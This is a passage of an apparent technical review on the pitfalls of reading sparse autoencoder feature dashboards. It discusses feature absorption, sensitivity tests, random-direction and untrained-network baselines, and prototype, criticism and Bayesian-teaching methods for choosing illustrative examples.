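They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features that looked clearest, with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the texts written to match their examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000.

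A low score could mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with features' real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. A few low scores may still be artefacts. Eight of the clear features had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of these, the generated texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, so no context came before them.

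This test and the letter test find different gaps. A language model that imitates examples of S-words may never write "short", so feature 6510 could have high sensitivity even though it doesn't fire on that word.

### Details that are not the cause

Dashboards highlight tokens according to how strongly the feature activates on them, and so do the displays that *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) prepares for a language model. But the cause of an activation may be an earlier word that isn't highlighted, or it may lie outside the displayed window.

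While choosing features, Tian and colleagues cut each activating example down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side, then ran the shortened text through the model. They kept a feature only if it still fired on at least 90% of its shortened examples. In the dictionaries with 65,000 features, 51% failed, and in those with a million, 79% did. For these features, some of the displayed snippets do not contain what made the feature fire.

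Examples can also mislead when they share a topic that is not what activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "web development instructions" on Neuronpedia. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. It responds to the Dart programming language, particularly names such as "package:flutter". Another feature, labelled as third-person singular verbs, actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these two cases to illustrate a new labelling method, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

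Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by finding features that fire more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the top 100 such candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into text with no reasoning in it. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination.

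For features that passed this test, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated them. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning so that the features stopped firing. No feature met all the team's criteria for tracking reasoning itself. The 45% to 90% figure may be somewhat high, because the team tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect. Their definition of tracking reasoning is also strict, since it requires a feature to keep firing under any rewording that preserves the logic.

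Ma and colleagues offer an explanation that also involves the sparsity penalty. Suppose a cue word such as "wait" contributes 1 along one direction, while the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 others, all at right angles, so the two parts have the same total length. With decoder columns of length 1 along these directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the best code subtracts $\lambda/2 = 0.2$ from each entry and sets entries smaller than that to zero. This leaves 0.8 for the cue and nothing for the reasoning. The resulting feature's examples would all be passages of reasoning, but the feature would respond to "wait". This is a simplified model of one step in an SAE, and real training is more complicated.

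Readers can notice some errors only by comparing two features. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows pairs of features side by side and had three interpretability researchers use it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. One of them noticed that feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fires on "state". Someone who read only the page for feature 13143 would expect it to fire on "state" too, but it doesn't.

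Splitting a concept does no harm if the boundary is meaningful. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with capital L and lowercase l, and a reader can predict which will fire. Kim and colleagues call the "sta" case incoherent splitting because the boundary is arbitrary. The three researchers' sessions ended with 57, 18 and 42 features in this category, less than 0.4% of the dictionary. The true number could be higher because, by default, the tool offers only pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.40, and an absorbing feature may share only a small part of its direction with the feature it replaces.

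### What the reader adds

People find patterns easily. In the BERT study, a single annotator found a pattern in a set of random sentences about a third of the time. Once a reader has a rule, confirmation bias makes it hard to give up, because most of the obvious tests support it. Someone who thinks that feature 6510 detects S-words might try "sun", "silver" and "seven", and the feature would probably fire on all three, even if it missed hundreds of other S-words. The reader learns more from a case where two plausible rules make different predictions, such as "Hates" outside a film title.

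This requires more than one candidate explanation. *SAGE* (2025) describes an automated method in which a language model proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them on the SAE and revises them. People reading a dashboard usually have to think of the alternatives themselves.

Reading someone else's label first may make this harder. One of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study read summaries of the automatic labels before the examples, and later changed their ratings of three features from badly to well explained. The other two usually formed their own idea first and made no such changes. Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. This evidence comes from only one person and three features, and at least one change seems right. For the label "missing", the researcher first found few matches, then noticed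 that phrases such as "citation omitted" fit.

Readers also see only the features that researchers chose to publish. If just 1% of the features in a dictionary of 16,384 had clear dashboards, there would still be about 164 good illustrations to choose from. In Kim and colleagues' study, the three researchers' final counts put 45% to 51% of features in the well-explained category and 43% to 47% in a category for features with no coherent pattern. These shares are rough, because the researchers judged about a hundred features each and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest with poor accuracy. Even so, readers can learn little about the average dashboard from a paper that shows ten clear ones. Someone with access to a network's weights can also alter the network so that its displays no longer reflect its usual behaviour.

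### Checks for each failure

To avoid depending on one corpus, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend searching a second, preferably of a different kind. The examples will also vary by chance, so a reader needs a baseline, which can be measured by drawing two sets of examples from the first corpus. Only differences larger than that baseline suggest an effect of the corpus.

Most of the other mistakes call for test inputs that the reader writes. One of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study asked for a box to type them in, which Neuronpedia's pages already have. The most useful inputs change one thing at a time:

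| Test input | Result that counts against the reader's rule |
| --- | --- |
| New texts that fit the rule but differ from the examples | The feature stays off, so the rule is too broad or the feature has gaps |
| The highlighted word in an unrelated passage | The feature fires, although the rule is about the topic |
| A passage on the same topic without the highlighted word | The feature stays off, although the rule is about the topic |
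| A paraphrase that keeps the meaning | The feature stays off, although the rule is about meaning |
| An example with earlier text removed | The feature stays off, so the cause lies in the missing text |

A handful of tests is rarely enough to find gaps. If a feature misses 10% of the texts it should fire on, a reader who tries 10 at random will see no miss about 35% of the time. With 30 texts, the chance falls to about 4%. When the feature stays off, the reader should check which other features fire on that word, since one of them may have absorbed the concept.

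Ablation can then test whether the model relies on that other feature, as it did for "short". It can also test whether the model uses a highlighted feature. The test needs a task that depends on the concept, and the ablation has to be done where the model still uses the information. Past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, removing features at the word itself has little effect on the spelling task, because attention has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

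## Why do random directions and untrained networks also yield convincing examples?

Networks tend to produce similar activations for similar inputs, so the inputs furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and share a subject. Even a random direction can therefore have coherent top examples. An untrained network can too, because it still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations. Experiments on both show that a direction can have clear top examples without being special.

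### Random directions in trained networks

Displays of single units rest on the assumption that units are more useful to inspect than other directions in the same layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this by comparing the images that most activate single units with those that have the highest activations along random directions. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the images for random directions also looked as coherent as those for units. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

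"Intriguing properties of neural networks" supports its claim with a few rows of pictures, which the researchers described themselves. For the digits, it shows four units and four random directions, and some of the descriptions contain an "or", such as an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. If a description can join two patterns with "or", someone can find one that fits nearly any ten digits.

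Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They used a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts such as objects, parts and textures. For each channel, they took the region $M$ where its activation is in the top 0.5% and compared it with the region $L$ labelled with a concept. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, summed over the whole collection:

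$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. Each layer is measured by the number of different concepts its channels detect.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to a layer of AlexNet with 256 channels, so that each new "channel" was a random mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and undoing it before the next layer leaves the network's classifications unchanged. But the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. A longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in two more AlexNets trained on other image collections.

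The two findings are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the strongest few images for each direction, while Bau and colleagues' score depends on all activations in the top 0.5%. A random direction's top ten images can share a subject even if the images below them don't. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their score misses any concept absent from the labelled collection, but this limitation applies to the original channels as well as the rotated ones.

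For language models, there is a blind comparison. In the study of BERT described earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues also gave their annotators the ten strongest sentences along random directions:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 6.8 |
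| Strongest along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6.9 |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 5.1 |

Neurons yielded patterns 5.8 times as often as randomly drawn sentences did, so a pattern is good evidence that the sentences were not drawn at random. But neurons and random directions yielded patterns about equally often, so a pattern is no evidence that the direction is one of the network's neurons. With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could still differ by about 20 percentage points either way.

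Channels may have an advantage over random directions in AlexNet but not in BERT because AlexNet applies the ReLU to each channel separately, which gives the channels a special role in the computation. The 768 numbers that Bolukbasi and colleagues took from BERT's last layer go through no such step, so each is less likely to represent a single concept.

### How a random direction acquires a theme

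Suppose a corpus has 1,000 topics with 1,000 texts each, and a model gives texts on the same topic similar activations. Along a random direction, let the topics' average activations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Within each topic, the texts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected values at the top are:

| | Average of the topic | Its strongest text | Its 20th-strongest text |
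| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading topic | 3.24 | 3.56 | 3.45 |
| Runner-up | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.16 |

The leading topic's 20th text ranks above the second topic's first, so a page of the top 20 examples would show a single topic. The direction has nothing to do with that topic, but some topic has to come first. The gap between the top two topics varies, and roughly two in three random directions give a page with only one topic. Most of the others would mix two or three topics, which a reader might take for a feature with several meanings.

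The effect depends on how tightly the texts cluster. About 15 of the 20 top examples would come from the leading topic if the standard deviation within topics were 0.5, and about seven if it were 1. If the model did not group texts by topic at all, the page would show 20 unrelated texts, and the reader would see that the direction has no theme.

Sampling from lower activations exposes the problem. In the original case, 20 texts chosen from each level would cover the following number of topics:

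| Activation | Topics among 20 texts |
| --- | --- |
| Top 20 | 1 |
| Around 2 | About 13 |
| Around 1 | About 18 |

The activation is positive for about half a million texts, and the leading topic accounts for only 0.2% of them. Someone who saw examples from every activation band would find no common theme to label.

Sparse autoencoders make such directions harder to recognise, because the bias in an SAE's encoder can keep a feature inactive until the weighted sum is high. If the random direction had a cut-off at 3.1, it would activate on about 92% of the leading topic's texts, 7% of the runner-up's and almost nothing else. The feature would be active on about 0.1% of all texts, an ordinary density, and 93% of its activations would be on the leading topic. Even its weak examples would mostly fit the label, so the feature would detect the topic fairly accurately although its direction is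 arbitrary.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

If activating examples reflect what a network has learned, they should look worse for an untrained network. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) found a clear difference of this kind in networks that learned to match sounds with video. The trained vision network had units with a strong preference for 10 of 34 classes of action, such as playing an instrument, and the trained audio network had them for 11. The untrained versions had such units for one class each. With a looser threshold, the vision and audio counts were 23 and 20 for the trained networks and 4 and 3 for the untrained ones.

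The difference can be much smaller for SAE features in language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Vector for each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
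| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Randomised, token vectors kept | Random noise with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix | As trained |
| Randomised throughout | Random noise, as above | Random, but the same wherever the token occurs |
| Step 0 | The starting weights, before any training | The starting vector |
| Control | As trained | New random noise each time the token occurs |

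For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. In the fuzzing test, it then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activate the feature. The three randomised versions scored far closer to the trained model than to the control. For the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they used other dictionary sizes.

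They also print a small random sample of features from each version of the largest model. In the fully randomised version, a feature at layer 20 activates on "Stark", and the passages that activate it most strongly are about Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. A feature in the step-0 version activates on "trainers", in passages about tennis coaches, training equipment and running shoes.

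One of the three features from the trained model is similar and responds to "Security". Another responds to "Development", mostly in the phrase "Economic Development". The third responds to fragments of code and an unreadable symbol, with no clear theme. Someone who saw only these pages might well think that the untrained networks had the cleaner features.

The pages do differ in how many words a feature covers. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

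$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, average entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers were less tied to one word. In the randomised versions, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. In the control, entropy was high in every layer, where a token has no consistent vector for a feature to respond to.

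A feature with high entropy could just be muddled, so Heap and colleagues also compared entropy with each feature's fuzzing score. In the randomised models, features that were active on more tokens generally had worse descriptions. The trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The average score doesn't show this difference, because a description such as "the word papers" can score as highly as a description of an abstract idea.

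### Why random weights preserve the structure of text

Suppose a token's activations are $x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two directions from a large set and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their strengths. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2)$$

The directions have changed, but there are still only two, with the same strengths. An SAE could learn the new directions and activate the same features on the same tokens.

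This formula leaves out some steps in a real network, such as the ReLU. Heap and colleagues therefore passed word vectors through a small random network that included a ReLU. SAEs could then reconstruct the activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity, even when the inputs were random noise. Random networks may therefore add some sparse structure as well as preserve what is in the text. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in a full language model.

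The control results suggest that preservation is a large part of the explanation. The control keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new vector at every occurrence, which removes any stable link between words and activations. Its fuzzing scores fell almost to chance, far below those of a random network with stable token vectors.

The examples from a random network are therefore accurate. The feature on the "Stark" page is active on that token, and Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation an untrained network performs. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the examples that the network learned something about the word.

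### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. The last column is the share of variance explained by SAEs of the JumpReLU type, with about 160 features active at a time:

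| SAE | What stays random | What training can change | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | Nothing | Everything | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and the decoder within that limit | 0.79 |
| Frozen decoder | The decoder directions | The encoder | 0.58 |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder weights | The activation thresholds and the decoder | 0.61 |

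Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability on 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. In the detection test, a second copy of the model used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, at various strengths, so guessing would score 0.5. The team reports summary scores of 0.87 for its baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

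The baselines did not all do equally well, however. With a design called BatchTopK, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, but only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and both decoder baselines had encoders that could learn freely, so their coherent examples are less surprising. Their dashboards could still be badly misleading about a feature's effect on the output, because a page from the frozen-decoder SAE could combine clear examples with a table of logit weights calculated from a random vector.

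The frozen encoder is the closest match to a random direction, and most of its features were hard to describe. The minority that scored well may have worked like the invented direction with a cut-off, and training may have set their thresholds so that each feature picked out the activations furthest along its direction.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A unit-length direction that keeps a component of 0.8 along its random start can put a component of 0.6 along almost any other direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so 0.6 is about 30 times what chance would give, and the SAE can learn a good deal within that limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature being able to reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$, but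 that doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6. They also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, but compared them on reconstruction, probing and editing, not interpretability.

They also read the passages that activate the best-scoring of the 200 features and found themes such as expressions about future events and deadlines, terms for measurement, and words that describe people as kind. Some of the examples they print come from an SAE with a frozen encoder, so such dictionaries can produce convincing pages. Reading only the best ones cannot show how common they are.

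In a smaller test on images, Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs for CLIP, a network that relates images to text, with untrained SAEs of the same design. For features active on fewer than 0.1% of images, they displayed images at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of activation. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Including images with lower activations therefore did not always distinguish trained features from untrained ones, although the comparison relied on the researchers' own judgement.

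Further tests measured how well a single feature can classify texts by a concept, and whether swapping feature values can edit one fact without changing others. The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on both, with 0.69 against 0.72 on classification and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The classification test picks the best feature out of tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues note that some are bound to fit a concept by chance. Trained SAEs still did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing, so saying that the baselines "match" them is an overstatement. The interpretability scores come from a single training run for each SAE, and a gap as small as 0.03 might change with another run.

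In a separate experiment, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when many of its features match nothing in the data's true structure.

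### Where training makes a difference

Other results show larger gaps between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model apart from a random one by their automated interpretability scores. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew.

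They also cite research on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They argue that rare words often carry specific meanings, so a random network that keeps words apart also keeps many concepts apart. A chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to a single symbol in the input. A network has to compute it from the whole position, and random weights are unlikely to do so.

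The scoring method may also account for part of the similarity. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who reportedly accepted the results but thought the automated pipeline partly explained them. Heap and colleagues' entropy results also suggest this, since a feature for a single word is easy to describe and score.

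*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* was later retitled to criticise the metrics instead. The revised version explicitly does not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their work a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Using a random baseline

A researcher can use random comparisons to find out how many coherent pages to expect by chance. Each kind leaves a different part of the process intact:

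| Baseline | What it leaves intact | What a clear advantage over it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen inputs | The corpus and the reader's tendency to find patterns | The unit or feature selects similar inputs |
| Random directions in the same network | Also the network's grouping of similar inputs | The chosen directions are better than arbitrary ones |
| SAEs on a randomised network | The text, the identity of each token and the SAE's training | The features depend on what the network learned |
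| SAEs with frozen random parts | The trained network | Learning those parts of the SAE improves the features |

The comparison is fair only if the baseline pages use the same corpus and selection scheme, and raters don't know which pages are baselines. Random directions also need an activation threshold, because a random direction is positive on about half of all tokens, and most of its examples would be weak and unrelated. An SAE feature that is active on one token in a thousand would look better just because it is active less often. Setting each random direction's threshold so that it is active as often as an SAE feature removes this advantage.

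Small samples are a problem here too. If 80% of one kind of page were coherent and 70% of another, a researcher would need about 290 pages of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The BERT study had only 25 and 33 sets. Pages from one SAE or one random network may also resemble one another, so Korznikov and colleagues recommend repeating the training with several random seeds where possible. They also advise reporting the gap on each measure separately, because an SAE can clearly beat a random baseline on reconstruction but barely beat it on interpretability.

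## Which examples should a good explanation contain?

What a reader learns from a feature's page depends on which examples it contains, even if the page clearly beats a random baseline. Dashboards mostly choose examples by activation strength. Research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI decisions understandable to people, instead chooses examples to suit a purpose. Some of this research looks for examples that represent a whole collection, and some looks for examples that would lead a particular learner to the right conclusion.

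### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, summarise a dataset with prototypes, which are typical members, and criticisms, which are members that the prototypes represent badly. They argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that people understand it better if they also see criticisms. On a dashboard, both would be texts on which the feature fires.

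To choose prototypes, the method needs a kernel $k(x, y)$, a number that is high if two items are similar. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are all the items and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the ones on display, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which doesn't depend on the display. The second lowers the discrepancy when the display resembles the dataset, and the third raises it when the display's examples resemble each other. The discrepancy is zero if the display matches the dataset in every respect the kernel measures.

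Suppose 80% of a feature's activations are on code and 20% are on recipes, and the kernel is 1 for two texts of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If the top five examples are all code, the squared discrepancy is 0.68 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.08. With four code examples and one recipe, it is 0.68 − 1.36 + 0.68 = 0.

Random or quantile sampling gives the right mix on average, but a single small page can be far off. About 33% of random five-example pages would have no recipe, and only 41% would have exactly one. The average squared discrepancy of random pages is 0.064, not much lower than that of the code-only page.

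### Choosing prototypes one at a time

A program can't try every possible page, because there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 examples from 10,000 firings. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo use greedy selection, which repeatedly adds whichever item gives the lowest discrepancy. For the invented feature, it works like this:

| Step | Squared discrepancy if the program adds code | If it adds a recipe | Choice |
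| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.28 | Code |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | Code |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Recipe |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.18 | Code |
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 | Code |

Greedy selection finds the best page here, but it doesn't always. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, gives conditions under which it reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible score, where the score is the first term of the formula minus the squared discrepancy. The guarantee holds if any two different items have almost no similarity. For a dataset of 100 items, the proof requires their similarity to be below about a millionth of an item's similarity to itself. A kernel that groups texts by theme can't meet that condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that matters for dashboards.

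Criticisms come from the witness function, which compares an item's average similarity to the dataset with its average similarity to the display:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j)$$

For the page with five code examples, $f$ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for code and 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 for recipes. The positive value means the page under-represents recipes, so a recipe is the criticism to add.

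The published method, however, ranks items by the absolute value of $f$, so code and recipes tie here. It also has a term that rewards variety among the criticisms, so if asked for two, it would return a recipe and a sixth piece of code, which would be useless. Someone adapting the method for dashboards should rank by the signed value, so that the page gains only the kinds of example it lacks. The page could then keep its top examples and add the firings with the highest values of $f$.

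### Four people and some foxes

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study with photographs of animals. Each question showed six groups within a species, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph from one of the groups. Participants chose the group they thought it came from, and random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Each of the four participants answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, and saw every type of display.

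| Display | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images, 100 per group | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three displays had the same number of images, so the criticisms replaced some prototypes. Accuracy was still highest with criticisms. Participants took longer with all the images than with a small random sample, and did no better.

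With only four participants, the study is far too small to show that criticisms help. If each participant's 18 scored questions were split evenly among the four displays, each display received about 18 answers, and the gap between the first two rows is about two answers. The larger gap between prototypes and random samples is more convincing, but it comes from the same four people.

The paper also lacked some comparisons. In NIPS's published reviews (2016), one reviewer noted that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another objected that the method for finding criticisms resembles outlier detection, but the paper doesn't compare it with any outlier detection method. The difference between criticisms and outliers matters for SAE features, because a feature's oddest firings may be noise. A criticism should represent a sizeable group that the page leaves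 out, and an isolated strange text may not belong to any group.

### Choosing examples for a learner

What people infer from an example depends on how they think someone chose it. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three ways of choosing. In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random and says whether it belongs to the concept. In strong sampling, they pick at random from the objects that belong. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the concept picks the examples that will best help the learner infer it.

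Suppose a reader is considering three rules for a feature: it fires on Python, on any code, or on any formal notation, including algebra. The right rule is any code. The reader starts with equal belief in each rule and knows that Python, JavaScript and algebra are equally common in the corpus. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

| What the reader sees | Python | Any code | Any formal notation |
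| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five Python passages, drawn at random from the firings | 97% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Five Python passages, the strongest firings | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One Python and one JavaScript passage, drawn at random from the firings | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| One JavaScript passage that fires and one algebra passage that doesn't | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, strong sampling makes the narrow rule very likely, because five random firings would rarely all be Python if the feature fired on all code. The second row assumes that Python activates the feature most strongly under every rule. The top five examples would then be Python whichever rule was right, so the reader learns nothing from them about which rule is right. A reader who treats these top examples as random firings will be 97% confident in a wrong rule.

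People seem to draw such narrow conclusions. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments in which children and adults learned a new word from one example or three, and applied it more narrowly after three. They also had participants play both teacher and learner in games about simple concepts, and their model predicted well which examples the teachers chose and what the learners concluded.

The last row contains the best examples for a teacher to choose. Two passages are enough because each eliminates one of the wrong rules, and the feature stays off on one of them.

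### Bayesian teaching with people

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied this idea to an image classifier. They wanted people to predict which of two categories the classifier would choose for a picture. Their method scores each possible set of examples $\{\tau\}$ by how likely a simulated learner, $f_L$, would be to give the classifier's answer $y^*$ for the picture $d^*$ after seeing those examples:

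$$P_T(\{\tau\} \mid y^*, d^*) \propto f_L(y^* \mid d^*, \{\tau\})$$

The simulated learner was a version of the same image network whose last layer could learn from a few examples. On each trial, participants saw the picture and, in most conditions, four training images, two from each category. Some also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the pictures, far more often than normal, because the team wanted to know whether people could anticipate its mistakes.

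| | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and saliency maps (66 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the classifier got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Pictures the classifier got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them. With one, they predicted more of its mistakes but doubted more of its correct answers. The improvement in the first row therefore depends on how often the classifier was wrong. If each group's accuracy stayed the same on pictures the classifier got right and on those it got wrong, people with the explanation would do worse overall whenever the classifier was right more than about 64% of the time.

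The examples probably contributed little to the gain. Across all 15 conditions and 631 participants, people who saw examples did not predict the classifier significantly better than people who did not, whether it was right or wrong. Carefully chosen examples worked better than random ones, but only for pictures the classifier got right. People anticipated mistakes better because of the saliency maps. In a separate study, people slightly but reliably preferred the helpful examples to random ones, as the method predicted.

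Yang and colleagues conclude that examples must be well chosen. Their results suggest that good examples may also have helped people recognise an unfamiliar category, such as a breed of terrier, and so give the same answer as the classifier without necessarily learning anything about how the classifier works. This would explain why the examples helped mostly with unfamiliar categories and did not help with the classifier's mistakes.

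Researchers could use the same method for a feature. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides Bayesian teaching into four parts: what the person should infer, the explanation, a model of the learner, and a model of the teacher. For a feature, the person should infer whether it fires on a new text, which a computer can check exactly. A language model could act as the learner, since Paulo and colleagues found that one wrote interpretations about as good as a person's. A program would then search for the set of examples that best helps the language model predict firings on other texts. The result would depend on how closely the language model's mistakes resemble a human reader's, which Yang and colleagues' experiments on a classifier don't settle.

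The framework also treats the person as a passive recipient, although its designers say they could extend it to people who ask questions. A reader with a live test box can already do this by looking for text that would distinguish between two rules.

### Representing the firings or teaching the boundary

A good set of prototypes represents the distribution of a feature's firings, while a good set of teaching examples shows where the feature starts and stops firing. For the feature that fires on code and recipes, the two pages would look quite different:

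| Page | Examples | What the reader can't tell from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | Four pieces of code and one recipe, all firing | Whether the feature fires on other instructions, such as those for assembling a bookcase |
| Teaching | One piece of code and one recipe that fire, and bookcase instructions that don't | That code accounts for 80% of firings |

The representative page is more useful for learning what the feature mostly does in ordinary text, while the teaching page is more useful for predicting whether it will fire on a new text. A dashboard could serve both purposes by labelling each group of examples with its share of the firings and adding passages on which the feature does not fire.

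A feature's page that includes criticisms still needs texts on which the feature stays off, because those texts narrow the reader's rule for when the feature fires, while criticisms widen it. Criticisms on a feature's page are texts on which the feature fires, although one of the NIPS reviewers treated criticisms as negative examples.

### Near misses

Readers learn very little from most texts that don't activate a feature. A feature with a density of 0.1% is inactive on 999 of every 1,000 tokens, and almost any rule predicts this correctly. Random negatives help only if two plausible rules make different predictions about them. Suppose the reader can't tell whether a feature responds to Python or to code in general, and 2% of the corpus is code in other languages. Twenty random passages would have only a 33% chance of including any of it.

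A near miss is an input that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the feature. To find near misses, researchers can rank the tokens that don't activate the feature by the encoder's value before the ReLU, $w_i \cdot x + c_i$. A token at −0.1 is a near miss and one at −8 is not. Researchers can also look for inputs that don't activate the feature but do activate a similar one, such as a feature with a nearby decoder direction.

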